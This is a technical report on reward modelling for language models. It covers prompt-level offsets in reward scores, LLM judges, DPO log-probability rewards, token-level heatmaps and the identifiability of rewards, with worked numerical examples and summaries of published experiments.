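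Raw scores still left a lot of room for improvement. The researchers calculated how well each reward model could have done with the best possible number of responses from each prompt, always taking that prompt's highest-scored responses first. The mean rating would have been 0.36 to 0.48 points higher. Correcting the order within prompts as well would have added at most 0.055. No real method could achieve these full gains, because the ideal selection benefits from chance errors in the ratings, but the results suggest that these reward models' main weakness in this task is in comparing responses to different prompts.

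Two other pools gave similar results. One contained summaries of 500 news articles, judged by the share of important facts they included. Centring reduced that share by up to 5.2 percentage points for five of the six models and left ArmoRM's almost unchanged. In the other pool, a program checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and centring reduced the share that passed by 6 to 11 points for all six models. Two language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse HelpSteer responses after centring, by 0.10 and 0.22 rating points.

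### Training on prompt means

The useful information in the core models' prompt means may have arisen by accident. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training can put it there deliberately. For a prompt with n responses, write r_i for the score of response i, h_i for its human rating, and e_i = r_i − h_i for the error. A bar marks an average over the n responses. The usual regression loss then splits into two parts:

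(1/n) Σ (r_i − h_i)² = (1/n) Σ (e_i − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

A reward model's mean squared error on a prompt's responses has two parts. The first comes from errors in the differences between responses, and the second is the squared error in the prompt's mean score. If people rated two responses 4 and 2, and the model scores them 2.5 and 1.5, the errors are −1.5 and −0.5, with a mean of −1. The first part is 0.25, the second is 1, and the total is 1.25. Adding 1 to both scores removes the second part and leaves the first unchanged.

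The researchers trained three versions of the same model. The first used the full loss with the correct mean ratings. The second used shuffled mean ratings, so each prompt had another prompt's target. The third omitted the second part of the loss, which left the offset as free as it is in preference training. They trained each version on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. The table shows test results on 1,123 other prompts, averaged over five training runs.

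| Model size | Prompt means in training | Mean rating of the top 30% | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version without prompt means ordered pairs of responses to the same prompt most accurately, but it selected a worse set than the version with correct means. For the larger model, the difference in selected quality was 0.118 points (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and it favored correct means in all five runs. A developer who chose between these versions using a benchmark of same-prompt comparisons would therefore pick the worse one for filtering data. The benefit came from the means being correct, because the permuted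 version also had a target for each prompt's mean and this did not help.

A second experiment, on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, included ordinary Bradley-Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Bradley-Terry model was considerably worse at choosing responses across prompts than the version trained on correct means. Its selections had a mean rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22. The two models were about equally good at choosing the best of four responses to each prompt, where the gap was only 0.016 and could easily have been chance.

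Peng and colleagues wanted reward scores that were comparable across prompts, so that a single cut-off would work for all queries. They trained WILDREWARD on users' reactions, sorted into the same four levels of satisfaction for every prompt. They tested it on 948 responses, each from a conversation in which the user had reacted well or badly, and measured the probability that a randomly chosen well-received response scores higher than a randomly chosen badly received one. WILDREWARD did better on this measure than several reward models trained on preference pairs.

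WILDREWARD had an advantage, though, because the test labels came from the same collection of conversations and much the same labelling procedure as its training data. On the HelpSteer pool, where it lacked this advantage, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it selected responses with a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the six core models.

Labelers could also compare responses to different prompts directly. Sun and colleagues argue that this would make the labels more accurate, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and larger differences are easier to see. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve and labelers get 67.5% of same-prompt pairs right. If average quality varied as much between prompts as it does among responses to one prompt, their formula would give 72.5% for pairs from different prompts. This assumes that, for a given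 difference in quality, comparing a recipe with legal advice is no harder than comparing two recipes. That seems doubtful, so the gain in accuracy may be smaller or absent.

### Variation that human ratings do not show

The Poolwise experiments also give evidence against taking score differences between prompts at face value. One diagnostic is the between-prompt variance share, the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. If the variance between prompts is 3 and the variance within them is 1, the share is 75%. The estimate corrects for chance differences between prompt means, so it can be slightly negative when there is no real variation between prompts.

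On HelpSteer2, the six core reward models had shares between 34% and 64%, while the human ratings of the same responses had a share of −1%. The reward models scored responses to some prompts much higher than responses to others, but knowing the prompt would barely help predict the raters' helpfulness scores. On the older HelpSteer data, the human ratings had a share of 26%, and eighteen reward models and judges had shares of 45% to 65%.

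The HelpSteer comparison is uncertain because only one person rated each response, and random errors in ratings make the human share too low. Depending on how reliable the raters were, the corrected share could be anywhere from 32% to 55%, which overlaps with the models' range. The HelpSteer2 share stays near zero after correcting for errors, but HelpSteer2's raters judged the responses to a prompt one after the other, which may have encouraged them to grade the responses against each other.

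Prompt length is a plausible source of unwanted variation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All seventeen models they tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, which is compatible with no difference. Filtering by raw score would therefore tend to remove responses to long prompts, even if they were as helpful as responses to short ones.

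The researchers also rescored every response after replacing its prompt with one fixed instruction. Responses to the same prompt still had similar scores, probably because they resemble one another in topic, style and length. However, the correlation between mean scores and mean human ratings on HelpSteer was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts and only between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. So similar scores for responses to the same prompt are not evidence that the reward model is measuring their quality.

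Prompt means can be informative even when their share of the variance is large. In a stricter test on HelpSteer, the researchers took a prompt's mean score from two of its responses and its mean human rating from the other two. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31, so the models did fairly well given that the human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38. In the same test on Reddit posts, with votes instead of ratings, the correlation was only 0.00 to 0.09, although votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54. Votes also depend on how many people see a post, which is not part of a reward model's input.

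A threshold chosen on one dataset can keep a very different share of responses on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of six core models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the models and about 32% for the sixth, the older Skywork model.

A developer who planned to keep 30% of the responses would have kept far more. Some of the extra responses may have been good enough to pass, since the two datasets contain answers from different language models. But the share of passing responses that people had rated below 2 also rose, from 0.4–3.1% in the half used to set the threshold to 3.4–8.5% on HelpSteer2.

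### Judges that look good overall

A scoring model can also have the opposite weakness, tracking quality across prompts but choosing poorly among responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined a GPT-5-based judge that scored responses from 0 to 100. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four responses to each prompt and a reference quality label for every response.

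The correlation between the judge's scores and the labels was 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable. It fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's mean from both the scores and the labels. Choosing the response the judge scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. That response was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

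The overall correlation looked good because most of the variance was between prompts: 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels. A judge that gave every response its prompt's average label would have a correlation of 0.9 with the labels, the square root of 0.81. But it would score all four responses to a prompt the same, so it could only choose between them at random.

The real judge had a milder form of this problem. It used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. When Landesberg had the judge compare two responses directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement in choosing between them, compared with 21% when it scored them separately.

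Recalibrating the scores of five judges by fitting increasing transformations raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but left their choices practically unchanged, because an increasing transformation cannot reverse the order of two responses.

For all five judges, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts. But ranking the judges by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by how well they selected responses, from GPT-5.2 (overall correlation 0.87, 69% of the possible improvement) to Llama-3.3-70B (0.31, 19%). Five judges are too few to establish a rule, but overall correlation may help a developer choose between judges. It is a poor guide to how much any of them will improve the selected responses.

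### Uses that need outside labels

Choosing among responses to one prompt, or comparing two policies on the same prompts with the same reward model, doesn't require labels to determine the offset. The offset matters when the policies have answered different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski simulated this by assigning different mixes of prompts to five language models in 20 different ways and ranking the models by mean score each time. For four of twelve reward models, the ranking always matched the one from the full set of prompts, but for another it differed in 12 of the 20 cases.

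Selecting the highest-scoring responses from a mixed pool requires outside labels for at least a sample of the pool, because how informative raw scores are depends on the data. Prompt means were informative on HelpSteer but nearly uninformative on the Reddit posts. The labels can show whether the selected responses are better than a random selection, and whether centring helps or hurts. They may not be enough to correct the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the ratings for half the HelpSteer prompts to fit several corrections, but none clearly improved on raw scores for the other half.

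A fixed cut-off needs labels from every new kind of data. To claim that every response scoring above 2 is acceptable, a developer has to use those labels to check what quality a score of 2 corresponds to in the new data. A developer who only wants to keep the top 30% of a new dataset can rank its responses by score without labels.

It is still unknown whether better selection leads to a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small model on data selected by raw scores and another on data selected by centred scores. The judges preferred neither model, but they often changed their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

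## Rewards computed from log-probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on the log-probability reward that Rafailov and colleagues described, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a response. DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. In their test on Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO policy's summaries better than the dataset's own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

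Some papers use the same formula to describe what a model values. A zero from this formula has an exact meaning, unlike a zero from a scalar reward model, but it describes how two models' probabilities compare, not how good the text is.

### Working back from the policy to the reward

The earlier formula for the best policy left out the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in full, it is

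π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The sum Z(x), called the partition function, runs over every possible response to the prompt. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows 16 billion two-token responses. Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

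Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. Then Z is 0.5 · e² + 0.5 · e^0.5, or about 4.52, and log Z is about 1.51. The best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Dividing each by 0.5 and taking the logarithm gives 0.49 and −1.01. Adding 1.51 to each gives the original rewards.

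The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The gap in the example is 1.5 with or without it. The Bradley-Terry probability therefore becomes

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log [π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)]),

which contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. DPO adjusts the policy π to minimize the negative logarithm of this expression for the choices people made.

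The log-probability reward for a single response leaves out β log Z(x), and nothing cancels that term, so the reward differs from the original by an offset that depends only on the prompt. In the example, a response with a reward of 0.5 ends up at −1.01. If the two original rewards had been −3.0 and −4.5, the best policy would have been identical, and the log-probability rewards would again have been 0.49 and −1.01. These values therefore cannot be used to tell a prompt with two good answers from a prompt with two bad ones.

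The omitted term is a kind of average of the rewards for the reference policy's responses, weighted towards the higher ones (1.51 in the example, where the plain average is 1.25). A log-probability reward therefore compares a response with what the reference policy would usually have written for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by an offset for each prompt, the log-ratio is the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

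That condition also limits the values the rewards can take. Suppose a reference policy solves a problem half the time, β is 1, and a developer wants a log-ratio of 1 for every correct solution and 0 for every incorrect one. The new policy's probabilities would have to add up to 0.5 · e + 0.5, or about 1.86, instead of 1, so no policy can meet the targets. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models that check their own solutions, warns that training log-ratios to match correctness rewards directly, without allowing for Z(x), makes the policy worse at generating text.

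The algebra works for almost any two language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* applies it by treating one existing model as if it had been trained from another, then computing the reward that would have produced the change. Such a reward exists even if no preference data was used.

Papers also differ in where they put β. In this report, β is the weight of the penalty and multiplies the log-ratio. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* weights the penalty by 1/β, which would mean dividing the log-ratio by β, but its formula for the reward multiplies by β. With a log-ratio of 3 and a β of 0.1, the reward is 0.3 under one convention and 30 under the other. One passage in *From r to Q* also omits β from the optimal policy and prints −Z(x) where the derivation gives + β log Z(x). These differences don't affect the ranking of responses to a single prompt,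 but they do affect the reward values that someone who copies a formula would report.

### Log-probabilities, log-ratios and scores

People often confuse three quantities that software can print next to a response.

| Quantity | What it measures | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, log π(y\|x) | How likely one model is to write the text | The model is certain to write it |
| Log-ratio, log [π(y\|x) / π_ref(y\|x)] | How two models differ on the text | Both models are equally likely to write it |
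| Scalar reward model's score | Predicted preference, relative to other responses to the prompt | Nothing that preference pairs determine |

Log-probabilities are never positive, so a negative one doesn't mean the response is bad. Log-probabilities and log-ratios can also rank responses differently. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and training raises the probability of the one-word answer "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.88 and that of a particular long sentence about Paris from 0.0001 to 0.001. After training, the one-word answer has the higher log-probability (−0.13 against −6.9), but the sentence has the higher log-ratio (2.3 against 0.10). A scalar reward model might score the two about the same.

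### The choice of reference and the length of the text

The reward compares two models, so replacing the reference policy changes it even if the trained policy stays the same. Suppose the trained policy gives response *a* a probability of 0.02 and response *b* 0.01. If the reference policy gave each of them 0.01, the log-ratios are 0.69 and 0, so *a* has the higher reward. If a different reference policy gave *a* 0.04 and *b* 0.01, the log-ratios are −0.69 and 0, so *b* has the higher reward. A prompt offset could never reverse their order. To reproduce the reward that DPO fitted, a researcher needs the exact reference model used in training.

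The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so longer responses tend to get more extreme rewards, whether positive or negative. If training made each token 2% more probable on average, a 100-token response would have a log-ratio of about 2 and a 500-token response about 10. If training made each token 2% less probable, the log-ratios would be about −2 and −10. Yang and colleagues point out that incorrect solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones, which makes the log-ratio unreliable for judging correctness.

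Their solution uses the log-ratio of one special token placed after the end of the solution. They train the policy so that β times this log-ratio is close to 1 after a correct solution and 0 after an incorrect one. Because the reward uses a single token, it no longer depends directly on the solution's length. The offset also almost disappears if the reference policy hardly ever produces the token. At a β of 0.1, a token with a reference probability of e^−20 adds only 0.00005 to Z, which stays very close to 1. A token with a probability of e^−9 would add 2.7, so it is important to choose an unused token. The correctness labels give this reward a defined zero and unit, which an ordinary log-ratio between two models lacks.

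### Why the sign misleads

The sign of the average log-probability reward depends on which model wrote the text, so a positive or negative reward does not by itself indicate approval or disapproval.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. For text drawn from the reference policy, the average reward is

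Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π),

and for text drawn from the trained policy it is

Σ_y π(y|x) · β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = +β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 each under the reference policy and 0.9 and 0.1 under the trained policy. With β at 1, the first token has a reward of log 1.8, or 0.59, and the second has a reward of log 0.2, or −1.61. The reference policy produces them equally often, so its text has an average reward of −0.51 per token. The trained policy produces the first token 90% of the time, so its text averages 0.9 · 0.59 − 0.1 · 1.61, or +0.37.

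These signs would be the same regardless of which token should have become more likely. For example, a policy trained to insult its users would give its own insults a positive average reward and the reference policy's polite text a negative one. So if a dataset consists mostly of text like the reference policy's, a negative average reward shows only that the policy has changed.

The range of possible log-ratios is also lopsided. If a response had a probability of 0.5, that probability can at most double, so the log-ratio can't rise above 0.69 but can fall without limit.

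### Falling rewards during DPO training

During DPO training, the rewards of the preferred responses often fall, which can look like a fault because the training is meant to favor those responses. The rewards of the rejected responses fall faster, so the gap between the two keeps growing.

The loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 1.5 and −1.5 give a loss of 0.05, and so do rewards of −2 and −5, because both gaps are 3. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) documents the fall in Pythia-410M, a small model, and notes that DPO also does not determine which responses gain the lost probability.

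In April 2024, *From r to Q* used the KL result for reference text to offer a mathematical explanation of why the rewards of preferred responses can fall during DPO. Before DPO, developers commonly fine-tune the model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference policy. The preferred responses then resemble text drawn from the reference policy, and the average reward of such text must become negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. The paper's experiments fitted this account. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned this way first, the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell during DPO. Without that step, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

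This cannot be the whole explanation. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the probability of the preferred answer still fell, even in models that had not gone through the fine-tuning. In one set of runs, they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" as a reply to a statement, and the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, a log-ratio of about −3.5. The KL argument explains why "Yes" could not gain much, since its probability was already close to 1, but it does not explain the drop to 0.03.

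In that case the probability went mostly to harmless alternatives, such as "yes" in lower case. But when the researchers trained the smaller model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two answers inside the network. Training pushes the model along the difference between its representations of "No" and "Never". What the two words share, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out, and the direction that remains may be that of an unrelated or opposite word.

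The effect also appeared in safety training. The same team used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations in the network prevented the drop.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give another reason. The DPO loss follows from the intended objective, whose penalty covers all possible responses. They prove that it also follows from a defective objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, typically two per prompt. If t is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, the response's contribution to the penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at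 t = 1. As long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under the defective objective cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to at most about 37% of its old value, so each one's log-probability reward is at most −β. They propose a different penalty whose minimum is at t = 1, but say the theory of the phenomenon is still partial.

The reward for preferred responses can therefore fall whether training is succeeding or failing seriously. Developers can tell which is happening by sampling responses from the policy and reading them.

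### Rare tokens and the mixture-weighted log-ratio

Log-ratios cause a further problem when researchers compare them across a whole vocabulary. Most tokens are absurd answers to any given question, and both models give them tiny probabilities. These probabilities can differ by enormous factors, producing large log-ratios, with no noticeable effect on the text the models generate.

Suppose one model gives a code fragment a probability of 10^−12 as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, and another model gives it 10^−8. The log-ratio is log 10,000, or 9.2. If the same models give the answer "Freedom" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, the log-ratio for "Freedom" is only 1.8. A ranking by log-ratio would put the code fragment above "Freedom", although both models would almost never produce the fragment.

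To deal with this, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* introduces the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR), which multiplies the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for a token's probability under the first model and q for its probability under the second,

MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

The code fragment now gets 0.00000005 and "Freedom" gets 0.35 · 1.8 = 0.63. The weighting keeps the sign of each log-ratio but changes the order of the tokens' scores and the gaps between them, so an MWLR gap no longer converts into a preference probability. The measure shows which tokens account for the visible difference between two models.

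The researchers tested it on a difference they had created. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples in which the answer to a question such as "What is the best thing in the world?" was one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience", "duty" and "hierarchy". The fine-tuned model answered nine new questions with words from the list. They then compared it with the original using eight candidate measures, to see which ranked the ten words highest.

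When the questions had the same chat formatting as in training, four measures recovered all ten words: MWLR, the log-ratio weighted by q alone, a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a log-ratio that treated all log-probabilities below −10 as −10. Without that formatting, MWLR and the q-weighted version tied for best. The team chose MWLR because swapping the two models only reverses its ranking and flips its signs, while the q-weighted version produces a different ranking. The main text says that MWLR outperformed all the alternatives, but it tied with at least one other measure both with and without the formatting. The test was also easy, since 50 passes over ten words create a much clearer difference than models ordinarily have.

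The team then compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the "greatest thing" question. Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" had the highest MWLR, at 0.50 in Llama's favor. A Markdown symbol for bold text, at −0.51, and "Love", at −0.39, were at the other end. Some of the other high-scoring tokens are hard to interpret. "Un", in third place, could be the start of "unity" or "unconditional love", which would hardly support a contrast between freedom and love.

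The contrast held across both model families. The researchers paired every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, which made 21 comparisons. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The difference generally grew with model size. However, the 21 comparisons reuse the same three Gemma models and all concern one question. Larger models may also concentrate more probability on their most probable answer, which would increase the MWLR without changing which answer that is.

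Raw log-probabilities provide broader support. The team used 54 questions to rank 82 nouns by their log-probability under each of the two smaller models. Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing in the world, so it doesn't just reflect which words each model uses more often. It also appeared in the models before instruction tuning. It matches the difference the study found between scalar reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

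All of these results are relative. In the comparison between Llama 3.2 3B and the largest Gemma, "Love" had the lowest score of any token, −0.64. If Gemma gave "Love" a probability close to 1, that score would mean Llama gave it about 0.4. So "Love" could be one of Llama's most likely answers even though it ranked last.

### Why these rewards handle rewording badly

A log-probability reward and a scalar reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss, but in earlier studies the log-probability reward was usually less accurate on new pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause.

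In their simplest experiment, models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. The researchers wrote four responses of each kind for training and then tested paraphrases of them. Both types of reward ranked the training responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the scalar reward models were still right every time, but the log-probability rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had reversed the ranking for nearly all the paraphrases.

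A scalar score depends on the hidden state at the end of the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of the other. Rewards computed from log-probabilities behave differently because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1. If training raises the probability of "Yes" as a reply from 0.5 to 0.8, the probabilities of "Sure" and all other replies must add up to 0.2. Raising the reward for one wording can therefore lower the reward for a synonym.

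In a simplified case where the hidden states stay fixed and every response is a single token, a log-probability reward provably learns nothing about tokens missing from the training data, and its accuracy on them stays at 50%. A scalar reward model can still order such tokens correctly if the hidden states are well organized.

The team then trained both types of reward on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of pairs each type ordered correctly. "Reworded" means paraphrases and translations for the chat data, and a different set of problems and solutions for the mathematics data.

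| Training data | Test data | Scalar reward model | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-probability rewards did worse than the scalar reward models whenever the content stayed similar and the wording changed. After training on chat, however, they were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this advantage to future work.

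Another proposed explanation was that a log-probability reward is harder to learn, because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The team tested this with a puzzle whose answers are much easier to check than to find. The task is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The log-probability reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scalar reward model, but the model never produced a correct route. Raising a correct answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion gives it a log-ratio of 6.9, which can be enough to rank it above the incorrect answers, but the model will still almost never write it.

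Removing the reference policy from the formula did not close the gap in accuracy either, and neither did training scalar reward models on the hidden states of all tokens instead of only the last. Sensitivity to wording remains the best-supported explanation. A researcher can check whether paraphrases of a response also get low rewards before concluding that a low log-probability reward reflects the response's meaning.

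## Token heatmaps made from log-probability ratios

The log-probability reward of a response is a sum with one term per token:

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t β log [π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)].

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose a trained policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, while the reference policy gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With β at 1, the terms are 0.41, −0.69 and 0. They add up to −0.29, the log-ratio of the whole response.

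On a heatmap that shows negative terms in red, zero in white and positive terms in green, the first token is green, the second is red and the third is white. The green and red look more or less vivid depending on the range of the colour scale.

A token is white when both models give it the same probability. If both give a false date a probability of 0.001, the date appears white, however bad the error is. Mostly red text isn't necessarily bad either, because text drawn from the reference policy has a negative average log-ratio whatever the other model was trained to do.

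*TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses these terms as the first step in what it calls token-level risk scoring. But it defines each term as the local deviation between the two policies, which does not by itself measure risk.

### A token's colour includes what comes next

*From r to Q* shows what a term means if the trained policy is the best possible one for some reward. Suppose each token earns a reward of its own, r(s, a), where s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far and a is the next token. The value of s, written V(s), is the reward that the best policy can expect to collect from that point to the end of the response, minus the beta penalty. A finished response has a value of zero. The best policy then satisfies

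β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text after adding the token a. The derivation is the same as for whole responses, applied to a single choice. What the policy gains by choosing a is the token's own reward plus the value of the text that results, r(s, a) + V(s′). The value of s takes over the role of β log Z(x) and makes the probabilities add up to 1:

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp([r(s, a) + V(s′)] / β).

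Each term in the heatmap is therefore the token's own reward plus the change in expected future value. This quantity, called an advantage in reinforcement learning, measures how much the token raised or lowered the expected total reward.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The reference policy starts its answer with the token "Can" half the time and "Syd" the other half. After "Can", it writes "berra" 90% of the time and produces a wrong word the other 10%. After "Syd", it always writes "ney". The only reward is 3 points for the token that completes the correct answer, and β is 1.

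| Token | Own reward | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can" | 0 | 2.26 | 2.90 | 0.64 |
| "berra" | 3 | 2.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| "Syd" | 0 | 2.26 | 0 | −2.26 |
| "ney" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Syd" has by far the strongest colour, although its own reward is zero. It is red because it rules out the correct answer. The token "berra" earns the entire reward but is almost white, because the correct answer was already very likely after "Can".

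The same thing can happen with whole words. If labelers disliked answers that end in a lecture, and the lectures usually began with "However", a heatmap could show "However" in dark red and the rest of the lecture in pale colours.

### Moving reward between tokens

The values in the formula are an example of potential shaping, a way of moving reward between the steps of a response without changing how complete responses compare. Assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every possible opening of a response, with Φ equal to zero for finished responses. The new token reward is

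r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

When you add up the new rewards of a complete response, each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so these potentials cancel. The only potential left is that of the bare prompt, which is subtracted as the same offset from the total of every response to that prompt.

Take a response of three tokens with rewards (0, 0, 3). Let the potential be 0 for the bare prompt, 2 after the first token, −1 after the second and 0 at the end. The new rewards are

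- first token: 0 + 2 − 0 = 2
- second token: 0 + (−1) − 2 = −3
- third token: 3 + 0 − (−1) = 4.

Both versions, (0, 0, 3) and (2, −3, 4), have a total of 3. Other responses keep their totals too. For example, the rewards for a response that starts with the same token and then ends change from (0, 1) to (2, −1), which still adds up to 1. Every predicted preference between complete responses is therefore the same, but a heatmap of the second version would show the middle token as bad.

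The best policy is also the same under both versions, so the log-ratios are identical. Even with a perfectly trained policy, the heatmap cannot show whether the middle token had a reward of 0 or −3.

For text, any two sets of token rewards that give every complete response the same total differ only by potential shaping. Each prefix of a response can be reached in only one way, token by token, so the difference between the two sets, summed over a prefix's tokens, defines that prefix's potential.

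Anyone who runs the same two models on the same text gets the same log-ratio at each token, up to rounding. But more than one token reward can explain these numbers, because any potential gives another that fits equally well. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), a method that relies on per-token log-ratios, accepts this and describes its use of the log-ratio as a convention.

The training data also don't fully determine how a response's log-ratio is divided among its tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) points out that the training loss depends only on the total log-ratio of each response. If a preferred response needs a total of 2, token terms of (2, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1) give the same loss. Knowing the ideal log-ratio of every possible response would determine the division, since the probabilities of complete responses determine the probability of each token.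 But a preference dataset typically has two responses per prompt, so the division depends heavily on how the network generalizes. The paper warns that the division may reflect formatting or other features that merely accompany success.

### What each kind of data can determine

A reward is partially identifiable if several candidates would fit even unlimited data equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which candidates remain for several kinds of data. Their results cover general decision problems, where an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. For a language model, each state is the part of the response written so far.

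If the data compare complete sequences of decisions, the reward is determined up to potential shaping. Observing the policy itself gives no more than that. The study considered two standard kinds of policy that choose better actions with higher probability, and in both cases potential shaping remained free. (A second kind of freedom, which concerns actions with random consequences, doesn't matter for text, because adding a token always leads to the same next state.)

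Comparing fragments, including a single step against an empty fragment, would determine the reward completely, except for steps that can never happen. In the three-token example, labelers would prefer the middle token to an empty fragment 50% of the time if its reward were 0, and 5% of the time if it were −3. But it is hard to imagine what that comparison would mean to a person reading half a sentence.

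The theorems rest on strong conditions:

- The data are unlimited, so the exact probability of every preference is known.
- Labelers make errors exactly as the logistic formula predicts. Without any errors, the data would reveal only the order of the totals, and the scale would be lost as well.
- Future rewards count for less than immediate ones, by a constant factor per step. RLHF usually has no such discount, but the cancellation in the three-token example works without it.
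- Comparisons may involve different starting points, which leaves one constant for the whole problem. Preference pairs always share a prompt, so each prompt keeps its own constant.

Real data do not meet the first two conditions, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that labelers are unlikely to behave exactly as assumed. A developer can therefore expect to learn less about token rewards than would be possible under the theorems' assumptions.

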